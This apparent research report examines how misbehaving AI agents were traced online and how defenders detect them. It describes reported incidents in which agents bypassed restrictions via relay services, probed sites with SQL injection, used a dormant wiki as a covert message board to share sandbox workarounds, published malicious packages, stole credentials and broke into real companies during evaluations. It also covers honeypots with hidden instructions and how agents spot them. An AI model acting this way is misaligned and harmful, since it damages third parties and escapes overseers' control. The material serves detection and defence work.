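Identity systems also create records elsewhere. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track a person's agents across every service they use. Websites could also follow a user through a lasting ID, as they could through a signing key unique to that user. *IDs for AI Systems* says that even if the ID contains no name, the operator may keep a database linking it to a customer, and hackers could steal that database or a government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says that losing anonymity could endanger some people and discourage whistleblowers.

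One answer is for the provider to give each website a different identifier for the same person, so that websites can't combine their records, although the provider still can. Another is to let the user hold a set of signed facts, known as a verifiable credential, and reveal only the ones a website needs. Maria could show the airline's payment page her spending limit without revealing her employer's name. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy, but say that tasks such as cancelling credentials would take more work than with OpenID Connect.

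Attestation raises a similar problem, because a unique hardware key could identify a machine to every website it visits. Direct anonymous attestation lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is.

These protections make some misbehaviour harder to detect. One of Anthropic's models scanned thousands of targets. If an agent doing this showed each target a different identifier, the targets couldn't tell from the identifiers that the same agent had scanned them all, and only the issuer could link the identifiers.

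*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in some criminal investigations. It leaves open who could request the identity and under what conditions. Police who receive a false tip from an agent may want to know who sent it, but a witness who uses an agent to submit a true tip may need to stay anonymous. The intermediary might have to decide whether to reveal the sender before anyone knows whether the tip is true.

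## Finding agents that misuse open websites and public tools

Few websites in 2026 could check an agent's ID or permission. Researchers and volunteers still found tens of thousands of traces of misbehaving agents, mostly in records that were already public, such as link-scan reports, a web archive, a wiki's edit history and a list of software packages. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a post for the security company Cisco, calls the activity linked to OpenAI "fully traceable through public records", which is a little too strong because those records don't contain the agents' instructions or reasoning. The records did show that some site owners had already been fighting AI agents they mistook for ordinary spammers or hackers.

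### Scan reports on urlquery.net

urlquery.net is a security service for checking suspicious links. A user submits a web address, and the service visits it from its own machine and publishes a report. An agent that can't reach a website directly can submit the address there and read the result in the report. This makes the service a relay, although that isn't its purpose. The report shows the full address that the service visited. For many data services, the address contains the whole query.

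Cable and colleagues, writing for the research nonprofit Transluce, published a set of about 30,000 scans that appeared to come from AI agents. The activity goes back to at least 6 March 2026 and continues to 16 September. In the March case, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. After a direct request and a web-page-to-text converter both failed, the agent wrote a small program and put it inside a web address. From mid-April, thousands of scans used this technique of putting a program inside a web address.

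After ordinary requests failed, agents tried to break into three sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library (25–26 May), the statistics site Data USA (28 May) and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20–21 June). Each site received only a few probes, and Cable and colleagues found no sign that any succeeded. But they could see only urlquery.net's public scans, not its private ones. The Australian government announced on the day of publication that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several of its websites, so the public scans may have missed the more serious activity.

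### Grading the evidence

Showing that an AI agent did something takes less evidence than showing whose agent it was. Cable and colleagues treated these as separate questions and marked the events on their timeline as higher or moderate confidence. They were less sure about some bursts of requests for theme-park figures and Thai government data in November 2025. Those requests were simpler than the later ones, and different agents may have sent them. The main reason for connecting them to the later requests is that later agents went to the same sources.

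The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that had used a German wiki, DseWiki, as a message board, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents in that group were its own. The researchers did not make the same direct link for the University of New Mexico.

Cable and colleagues also considered whether the agents had learned this behaviour in training. The agents seemed to progress from simple lookups in November to workarounds in March and attempted break-ins by May, which the researchers call consistent with learning but not proof of it. A newer model or a harder set of questions could have produced the same sequence, and only the developer's records would show the cause.

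### Working out a task from its queries

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch and save a page when a visitor asks. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil-rights data about schools, an average of more than two a second over the day.

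Each query to the website's data service contained three codes, for the survey year, the thing measured and the state. The researchers worked out what the agents' codes meant:

| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Survey year | 9 | 2017–18 |
| Measure | 130 | Students reported as victims of race-based bullying |
| State | 11, 28, 41, 46 | Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia |

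The state codes are the positions of GA, NC, SC and VA in an alphabetical list of postal abbreviations that includes the District of Columbia.

The next step was to find a question whose answer depended on these figures. One in DeepSearchQA, a public set of test questions from Google, matches the year, the measure and all four states. It asks which of the states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

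The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 249,900 ways to choose four entries from a list of 51, before counting the different years and measures. The true odds are less extreme, because people don't choose states at random and these four are neighbours on the Atlantic coast. The match also covers only half of the ratio, since the codes that Cable and colleagues list include the bullied students but not the counsellors. Even so, a test question explains the match much better than a general interest in school statistics does.

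More than 10,000 of the requests, or about one in twenty, also carried a tag beginning with "oai". Cable and colleagues report that 99.6% of the tagged requests used a combination of the three fields, and conclude that the senders were trying to answer the DeepSearchQA question. This figure is less convincing if it counts requests that used the fields, whatever codes they contained, because anyone who queried that part of the site would use the same fields. Their example of a tagged request has year 10, measure 1 and state 1, none of which the question needs. It could still belong to the same task, because the agents had to discover which code stood for which year and often did so by trying one number after another.

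A program probably generated a new tag for each request, perhaps to make every address unique so that the archive would fetch the page again. In the example, the digits after "oai" begin with a Unix timestamp (the number of seconds since the start of 1970) for 08:03:28 that morning, 17 seconds before the archive saved its copy.

The question can be answered with eight numbers, two for each state, but the site received more than 25,000 requests for every number needed. A developer could have caused this by giving the same question to many copies of an agent, as happens in training and testing. One badly written program stuck in a loop could also have produced much of the traffic.

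One of these requests was an attempted SQL injection. In the 37 seconds before it, the archive recorded nine requests with odd values for the state, including 0, −1, 99, 999, an empty field and several ways of writing two states at once. A programmer might try all of these innocently, to find out whether one query can return several states. The tenth request contained a fragment of a database command, which has no innocent use. Cable and colleagues say they can't tell what the first nine were for without seeing the agents' reasoning.

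Knowing the probable task helps explain why anyone would attack a site for statistics it offers for free. The task doesn't identify the operator, because any developer can run a public test.

### A smaller case in Canada

On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada. The agents were looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attack payloads (text meant to exploit a flaw in the site), which apparently failed. An alarm based on volume alone would probably have missed this, since so few requests over two days are not unusual for a national archive. A search for database commands in the query fields could have found the payloads.

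Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those of agents they have attributed to it. They found no case of agents obtaining non-public information in either set of records. Officials in both countries reported no sign of compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

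### A message board on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German wiki that had received only 20 edits in a decade. In May and June 2026, AI agents turned it into a message board, as Von Arx and colleagues (2026) reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents were looking up facts online to answer timed questions, which usually came in series of five. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for its first question but only about a minute for each later one. The agents were meant to read the internet without writing to it, but the wiki's old software let visitors save text through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page. The agents used this to share answers and ways around their restrictions with one another.

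Von Arx and colleagues count about 18,000 posts. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, roughly 17,000 were edits on DseWiki and the rest were on other sites. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* places all of them on DseWiki, but the first account fits better with the researchers' statement that the agents used several sites. The agents signed their posts with 3,700 different names, an average of about five posts per name, so a name didn't reliably identify one agent over time, and the number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents.

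About 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud provider. On a hobbyists' wiki, this is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence about who ran the agents, since Azure has many customers. Some of the names were more specific, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June.

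The wiki's moderator noticed the agents' posts long before any researcher did. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the moderator cleaned up the "spam" on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, 650 times as many as the wiki had received in the previous decade. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one.

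On 19 June, an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. Agents began to make backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ", and one left a notice telling others where to look if a page disappeared. This is among the best evidence in the case that the visitors were AI agents. A fixed spam program might repost a deleted page, but it wouldn't normally work out the moderator's method and explain it to others. The moderator had diagnosed the pages as spam, which was incomplete but good enough to justify deleting them.

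Deleting pages could also have destroyed the evidence, but DseWiki kept a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters. Von Arx and colleagues used these copies to reconstruct nearly all the deleted pages. A site owner who removes suspicious posts from view can preserve evidence deliberately by keeping the text, the time and the sender's address.

The researchers found DseWiki without a tip, by looking for places that offered what a restricted agent would need. They wanted to find AI agents on the internet and, as Willison recounts, asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of software a visitor could write to with an ordinary page request. Its list included early wikis, so they looked at some.

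### Two thousand packages at RubyGems

RubyGems, the public registry for software written in the Ruby language, stopped accepting new users on 12 May 2026 because newly created accounts were flooding it with packages. It reopened registration on 16 May. A board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the registry, called the flood a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

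Security companies couldn't see why packages uploaded to the RubyGems registry were collecting pages from British local-government websites, which anyone could read for free. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI agents doing lookup tasks had uploaded the packages so that RubyDoc.info, a service that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, would run the packages' code and fetch the pages for the agents. The agents also tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw in the registry that its maintainers didn't yet know about. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether this worked.

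The size of the flood is uncertain. Kitts and colleagues attribute more than 2,000 packages uploaded on 11 and 12 May to the agents. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend, which took part in the response, describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. RubyGems reported removing more than 500 malicious packages. These figures may count different things. For example, one may cover everything uploaded during the flood and another only the packages that resembled the agents' work.

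Kitts and colleagues give several reasons for their attribution. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. A commercial detector also rated some of the packages as entirely AI-generated. This rating adds little, because by 2026 people were also writing malicious code with AI, and a text detector can't show whether a person or an agent uploaded the package.

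The most convincing evidence in Willison's 2026 post, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is the attack's resemblance to the DseWiki case. The packages sought similar files and used some of the same tricks, including the same service for converting web pages into text. One agent left a comment in its code describing the package as a "malicious crawler" for documents from the London borough of Southwark. Without the similar case, that comment would have looked like a criminal describing their own tool. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's response that the tasks were benign, which is compatible with the researchers' account that a harmless task led to harmful methods.

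Evidence was already public two months before Kitts and colleagues published their report. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry dated 7 July in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists a malicious package called "oaifetchgemugkejy". Another package, "oaitest1778473828", is named in the same way as the tag on the Education Department requests, with "oai" followed by a Unix timestamp, in this case from the early morning of 11 May. Programmers often add timestamps to names, so this is a small similarity, but it fits the other evidence.

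### Searches by volunteers and site owners

Each published case gave other people something to search for. Within hours of the DseWiki report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Kitts and colleagues credit him with first noticing the RubyGems uploads.

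Agents had made close to 30 edits to one of the sites, a high-school chemistry teacher's wiki, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. On simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on Iowa cancer statistics. Vanderbilt University's public page of visitor statistics showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news article. The agents had attached their queries for FBI crime data to these requests, along with someone's access key for the FBI's service. The crime data was public, but the agents had picked up keys that other people had left exposed online.

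Most of these finds were small, and many had no independent confirmation. At the time of the Axios report, volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. Searching for "oai" finds agents that write "oai" but misses any that leave no name, so the published list can't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehaved more than other companies'.

Later volunteer reports on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page describe models from other developers (MiniMax, GLM and Grok) that tried to get around registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. None of these attempts is confirmed to have succeeded. In another report, agents analysed a jazz recording to answer a question from the test Humanity's Last Exam, and one of them spread its code across 42 web addresses. The volunteers inferred the task but listed the model and operator as unknown. The agents that Eicher and colleagues traced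 to Tencent's cloud also used urlquery.net to look up places on a Chinese map service.

A site owner can search records that volunteers can't see. After the first reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems for similar activity. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found agents trying to use a citation tool and a shared notepad to fetch data from other websites. The attempts with the notepad failed. Some agents had also left notes there about their tasks, but the foundation saw no sign that the notes led to coordination.

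Wikimedia also found edits, but none were on pages that general readers would see. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but these agents did not meet those conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI operated them, and that heavy automated traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation also published a list of the edits, which other site owners can compare with their own records.

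### How the clues can mislead

Names are the easiest clue to search for but also the easiest to fake, since anyone can type "oai" into a web address. A model can be wrong about its own name, as the Tencent agents probably were when they called themselves Claude. A search for "oai" in the town library's logs might also return years of harmless requests from other libraries, because libraries have long shared catalogue records through a standard from the Open Archives Initiative, also abbreviated OAI.

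Visits to the same obscure pages are better evidence, because few visitors would independently want both Thai drug statistics and century-old Canadian divorce records. But two developers who run the same public test will send their agents to the same pages. Publicity also weakens the evidence, because once a report names a site, curious readers visit it and some send their own AI agents.

Dates help with both problems. After September 2026, someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could copy the names, targets and tactics from the published reports. Anyone trying to frame it in May, when the RubyGems packages appeared, would have had to imitate agents whose activity on DseWiki nobody had yet reported.

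Trying numbered codes in order suggests automation, but not specifically AI. A search engine's crawler or a student's short script may do the same. The visitor is more likely to be an AI agent if it stops once it finds the right code and then requests only the few figures needed to answer one question. Even then, a person could have found the code and used a script to download the figures.

A visitor that tries a new method after each failure looks more like an agent than a fixed script, which usually repeats itself or gives up. A determined person also tries new methods, though usually more slowly. The records may also make several visitors look like one. The ten unusual requests to the Education Department came within 37 seconds and look like a single train of thought, but two or more agents working on the same question could have sent them, since more than 200,000 requests went through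 the same archive that day.

Activity on different sites may be connected if it stops suddenly at the same time. Use of the technique that agents had relied on at urlquery.net since April fell sharply on the same day as the activity on DseWiki. If the two were unrelated, and the first was equally likely to end on any day in the five months from mid-April to mid-September, the chance of both ending on the same day would be less than 1%. But a shared cause could be a cloud provider's outage or a change at a service that both groups used, rather than something the developer did.

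Before inferring why agents stopped, investigators also have to check what the receiving party was doing at the time. The flood at RubyGems ended around 13 May, the day after the registry closed sign-ups, so its end doesn't suggest that the operator had noticed anything. On DseWiki, the moderator had been deleting pages for nearly three weeks without stopping the agents, so a decision at OpenAI is the more likely reason they stopped on 22 June. They returned for two days in July with a different topic, so whatever stopped them hadn't completely blocked their access to the wiki.

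## Detecting an AI agent that breaks into a system

The agents that left traces on urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt seem to have failed when they tried to break into websites, but other agents have succeeded. Once an intruder is inside, the owner can examine more than web requests, including commands, logins, file reads and calls to a cloud provider. Security teams have long searched these records for human intruders and malware, and they use two main methods.

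### Known attacks and unusual activity

Signature detection compares activity with patterns from earlier attacks, called signatures. A signature can be as narrow as the hash of one malicious file or as broad as a database command in a form field meant for a name. Narrow signatures raise few false alarms, but they detect only attacks that someone has already seen and described.

Anomaly detection compares activity with what is normal for a system. Suppose a program on a library's server converts posters to PDF and has never opened a command line. If it opens one, the library's monitoring software can raise an alert, even if nobody has seen the attack before. Anomaly detection will also raise alerts about harmless but unusual events, such as a librarian logging in from a holiday cottage, and it misses intruders who do nothing unusual.

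Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, has rules of both kinds. One flags a web server that starts a download tool, a familiar sign that someone has taken over the server. Another flags an access key for Amazon's cloud when someone uses it from a new address.

An AI agent that uses known attack techniques triggers the same detection rules as a person who uses them. For example, a signature for SQL injection matches the text entered in a form field, regardless of who wrote it. A login with a stolen password contains no attack text to match, so defenders can detect it only from its circumstances, such as an unfamiliar network.

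Clark (2026) argues in *AI agent at the wheel*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig, that signatures of particular attackers may become less useful. A criminal who reuses a script leaves the same typing error and the same order of commands on every victim's machine, but an agent composes new commands for each target. Clark therefore recommends looking for what intruders are trying to achieve, such as reading stored credentials or copying a database. Elastic gives similar advice after studying the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Both companies sell products that do this, but the reasoning applies whichever product a defender uses.

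### The intrusion that Sysdig recorded

On 10 May 2026, Sysdig recorded what it says was the first intrusion it had captured that was driven by an AI agent. The intruder entered through marimo, a tool for running Python code in a browser, and eventually got into an internal database. The timeline below mentions SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote machine's command line.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
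|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to marimo through a known flaw |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching the machine for credentials |
| 19:26:31 | Used a stolen key for an Amazon cloud account |
| 19:26:52 | Began requesting an SSH key stored in that account |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to an internal gateway with the SSH key |
| 19:32:23 | Sent the last database query that Clark lists |

Clark says the intrusion took under an hour, although these times span 69 minutes. Attackers had used the marimo flaw before, so an up-to-date copy of marimo would have stopped this intrusion at the first step.

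The intruder also made 12 requests to the cloud account in 22 seconds and spread them over 11 Cloudflare addresses. A rule that grouped requests by access key would have counted all 12 together, while grouping them by address would have given counts of only one or two.

### Possible marks of an agent

Clark concludes that a language model composed the commands on the gateway during the attack. The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists similar signs, including parallel execution, repeated actions and invented details in logs. OpenAI confirmed that its models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody has confirmed who or what was behind the one at Sysdig, so Clark's conclusion depends on the commands themselves.

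Parallel actions are easy to spot but are weak evidence of an AI agent. The intruder opened eight SSH sessions from six addresses in 113 seconds, which Clark considers impossible for a person typing. But Clark also says the addresses came from a pool that gives each request a new one, so one person's commands could also have appeared to come from several places. The five commands with published times arrived 8 to 22 seconds apart. Scripts and teams of people also work in parallel. Pasquini and colleagues found that some agent harnesses run a model's actions in parallel, while others run them one at a time.

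Adapting quickly to something unexpected is better evidence of an AI agent, because a script can only act in ways its author planned and a person needs time to read. In the Sysdig case, the intruder displayed a file containing a database password and used it within 13 seconds. Clark concedes that a well-written script could do this.

Clark puts more weight on the intruder's choice of database tables. Nothing on the gateway showed which application owned the database, yet the intruder went straight to a table called "credential" and then to five others, as if guessing what such a database would contain. A simpler explanation is that the intruder read the names in a list of tables, which it had requested from the database eight seconds earlier. The command for that request, as Clark prints it, has misplaced quotation marks and would probably have failed, which supports the idea that the intruder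 guessed the names. But Clark also reports that the intruder obtained the database's structure, which suggests that it received the list.

Agents aren't always fast. Anthropic reports that the runs in its July incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that the three it describes in detail contained roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions. That is an average of at least 17 seconds per action, which a person could match. Working through the night without a break may be a better sign of an agent, although a team working in shifts can do the same.

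Repeated commands can be a sign that an agent has lost track of its results. Elastic reports that the responders at Hugging Face saw commands repeated seconds after they had succeeded, perhaps because several copies of the agent were working at once. But ordinary software, such as a payroll program, will also usually resend a request if it doesn't get a response in time, and a badly written program may keep resending it after the response arrives.

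Language models sometimes invent a password, file name or identity and then use it, which leaves the invention in the target's logs. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents declared a model name 16,925 times, and 7,854 times they gave the name of another model, often a retired one. But human attackers also lie about who they are, and password-guessing tools try usernames that never existed at the organisation. A request to the library's server for a "backup.sql" file that was never there most likely comes from a scanner working through a list of common names.

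The last sign is that the commands were written so a program could read their output. The Sysdig intruder printed a line of dashes between results, cut long output to a few dozen lines, discarded error messages and turned off the feature that shows text one screen at a time. A person can tell where one result ends and the next begins without the dashes, and a script's author would normally save everything to a file. The dashes and cuts help a language model, which has to read all the output in one block and can hold only a limited amount. Clark accepts that a careful human programmer could have any one of these habits but finds the combination conclusive.

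One block of commands also began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". There is no reason for a finished script to contain such a remark. But Clark compares only a script, a person and an agent. A person who pasted in each command from a chatbot would leave the same comment and dashes, though the short gaps between commands would make this hard to keep up, if not impossible. So the evidence that a language model wrote the commands is stronger than the evidence that it was acting without a person.

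Defenders who correctly identify an AI agent may have found a staff member's rather than an intruder's, because many organisations' own staff now use coding agents, which write commands in much the same style. None of these accounts measures how often the marks appear in harmless work or in intrusions by people, so nobody can calculate how many alerts based on them would be right. Elastic advises using the marks as context for an alert raised on other grounds, not as a reason to block anything.

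### Honeypots and planted credentials

A defender can get clearer evidence by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system with no real users. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so the defender doesn't need to separate intruders from customers.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to catch AI agents that break into servers. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, set up decoy SSH servers at ten addresses and hid messages to language models in the login banner, some files and the output of common commands. In one message, they asked the reader to enter a secret command that included the name of the first US president. An ordinary bot couldn't interpret the request, and a person would need time to read it and type. The researchers' own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

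In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from potential AI agents. Not all eight were convincing. One visitor followed the hidden instructions with a median delay of 1.7 seconds, which passed both tests. Another followed them but often took more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov suspected a person was playing along. The hidden instructions caught few agents at the time, but more may have been active, because the count leaves out any that ignored the instructions.

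Newer models recognise such messages. Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, put a well-known form of hidden instruction on a decoy server, asking attacking agents to name their model. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave the true name, and every agent identified the text as an attempt to manipulate it. Some also warned their operators that the server was a trap. When a decoy instead required the model's name as a routine part of setting up a connection, agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs.

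The hidden instruction partly worked. The agents sent 27 messages to the address it named, though these had false names or no content. A defender who only wanted to know whether the visitor was a language model would have found out, but the instruction would also have revealed the decoy.

A simpler method is to plant a fake password or key in a file where an intruder would look, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. This catches people, scripts and agents alike. It would work well against agents such as Anthropic's, which repeatedly searched for credentials and tried the ones they found.

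Planted credentials can also help identify the intruder's harness if they are formatted differently. Pasquini and colleagues left three such credentials in a decoy's log. Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, hides the middle of anything that looks like a key before the model reads it. OpenClaw hides different formats, and Claude Code hides none. The defender can see which credential the intruder tries and whether part of it is missing. A small public deployment of the group's traps has recorded real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model in a harness that the researchers hadn't tested.

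Decoy systems, or honeypots, work only while intruders believe they are real. *Rouxii* (2026) found that three AI hacking tools, without being told what to look for, correctly explained why a system was a honeypot in 11% to 19% of the decoys they engaged with. For instance, they noticed that a server accepted any password. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the best of the three reached 97% on open-source honeypots when given a list of clues.

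Defenders can make decoys more convincing by having a language model write the replies. In *Honeyval* (2026), such decoys fooled most of the AI agents that attacked them, kept them engaged longer than decoys with fixed rules did, and usually cost less to run than the agents. *InferD* (2026) argues against this approach for decoys that imitate servers running AI models. Its decoy generates responses without a model, but uses the hidden-message technique from earlier work on catching agents.

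### Anthropic's three evaluation incidents

Few organisations run decoys, and the companies that Anthropic's models entered in 2026 had to rely on ordinary monitoring. In all three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The models used basic techniques, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the evidence.

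Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found a real company with almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it then downloaded the email addresses of all 433 users, read chat histories and deleted an account. It lost access when the company's server stopped responding. The company could have noticed several signs, including accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("CTF" stands for "capture the flag"), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

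In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read a document in the exercise with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. PyPI's sign-up process had bot protection and refused some email providers, but the model eventually found a disposable address from a provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It published three versions of the package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 machines had run it.

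Anthropic later concluded that all fifteen machines probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. The harm came from one scanner, whose credentials the model stole and used to enter a live database. Removing the package didn't end the attack, because the model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

In the third incident, an internal research model lost its target because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model scanned thousands of other machines, then broke into one company's systems using SQL injection and credentials from an exposed debugging page. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. More than 450 actions after the break-ins began, it identified the company as real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within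 ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs, found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. The earliest activity dated from April.

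By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected, including the victim of a fourth incident, which happened in January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password in a file, gained administrator access, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information. Detection rules commonly cover each of these steps.

Two companies are a small sample, and Anthropic doesn't say what monitoring they had. Still, their cases show that an intruder can go undetected even when it uses familiar techniques and makes no effort to hide. Anthropic had also missed the intrusions. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but says it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

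A plain warning might have limited the damage in the first incident. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with a notice on the real company's system that the system was in live use and access was not permitted. The model acted against the company in about 23% of these replays, down from about 69% without the notice, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A record showing that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already had that information. The notice worked on a model that assumed it had permission, so a warning would probably do much less to stop an attacker's agent, which would not be acting on that assumption.

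### A campaign that the developer detected

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025 after noticing suspicious use of its own service that September. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and notified affected organisations.

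A developer in that position can see one customer's activity against all thirty targets, while each target sees only its own share. But the developer has to watch the right records, which Anthropic wasn't doing for its evaluations in spring 2026. The developer also loses this view if the attacker runs a downloaded model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The targets of such attacks can't count on a developer to warn them.

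### Whether defenders need to know that the intruder is an AI

Defenders don't need measures specific to AI agents to stop most intrusions. The NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. An earlier NCSC assessment expected the use of AI to find flaws and work out how to exploit them to be the most significant development. It also predicted more attacks through known flaws on systems without the latest fixes, and the marimo intrusion fits that prediction.

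Sophos, another security vendor, draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face incident. The intruder exploited a flaw, stole credentials and used them to move further into the network, as human intruders do. The strongest objection is that, in the same incident, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, for which no signature could have existed. Sophos replies that defences which block the general technique also work against unknown flaws. That is sometimes true, but the NCSC's finding describes the attacks it saw in 2026 and doesn't show what more capable agents could do.

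The last stage of the Sysdig intrusion took less than two minutes, so staff who responded to an alert an hour later would have been too late to stop it. Defenders can prepare for attacks this fast without knowing whether the intruder is an AI agent, because fast human-written scripts require the same preparation.

Knowing that the intruder is an AI becomes more useful after the first alert. Investigators who suspect an agent can expect repeated commands and invented details, so they will waste less time looking for a file that never existed. They may also find text that reveals the agent's task. Elastic notes that the searches at Hugging Face contained terms from the test that OpenAI's models were trying to pass. A spy or thief would have had little reason to search for those terms, and an investigator who recognised them could have asked who was running that test.

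## Setting alarm thresholds and choosing a response

Alarms about intruders are useful only if staff keep paying attention to them. A detector can catch nearly every harmful session and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless sessions are far more common. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works out how serious this problem is. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is harmful.

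Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every harmful record could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. With 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He assumed these figures, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

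### A million sessions a day

Suppose a shop's website has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The detector's precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the shop would need about 46 people working eight hours a day.

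Precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of harmful sessions caught and *f* is the false-positive rate. Catching all 1,000 harmful sessions would leave the shop's precision at about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to about 49%, with 950 true alarms and 999 false ones.

Precision also depends on where the shop uses the detector. During an attack on the login page, perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 sessions there are harmful. The original detector would raise 950 true alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. The shop can therefore reasonably act on an alarm at the login page that it would ignore on a product page.

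### Combining two signals

The shop could also raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same session. If both detectors are like the original and their errors are independent, alarms would cover about 903 of the harmful sessions (95% of 95%) and about 100 of the harmless ones (1% of 1%) each day. Precision would rise to 90%, but the shop would miss about 97 harmful sessions a day instead of 50.

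In practice, the same harmless cause often sets off both signals. Someone using the Tor privacy browser may have an odd fingerprint and a shared IP address with a bad reputation. The table below shows how quickly this reduces precision, assuming the two detectors still catch 903 harmful sessions between them.

| Chance that the second detector also flags a harmless session flagged by the first | False alarms | Precision |
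|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 64% |
| 10% | 999 | 47% |
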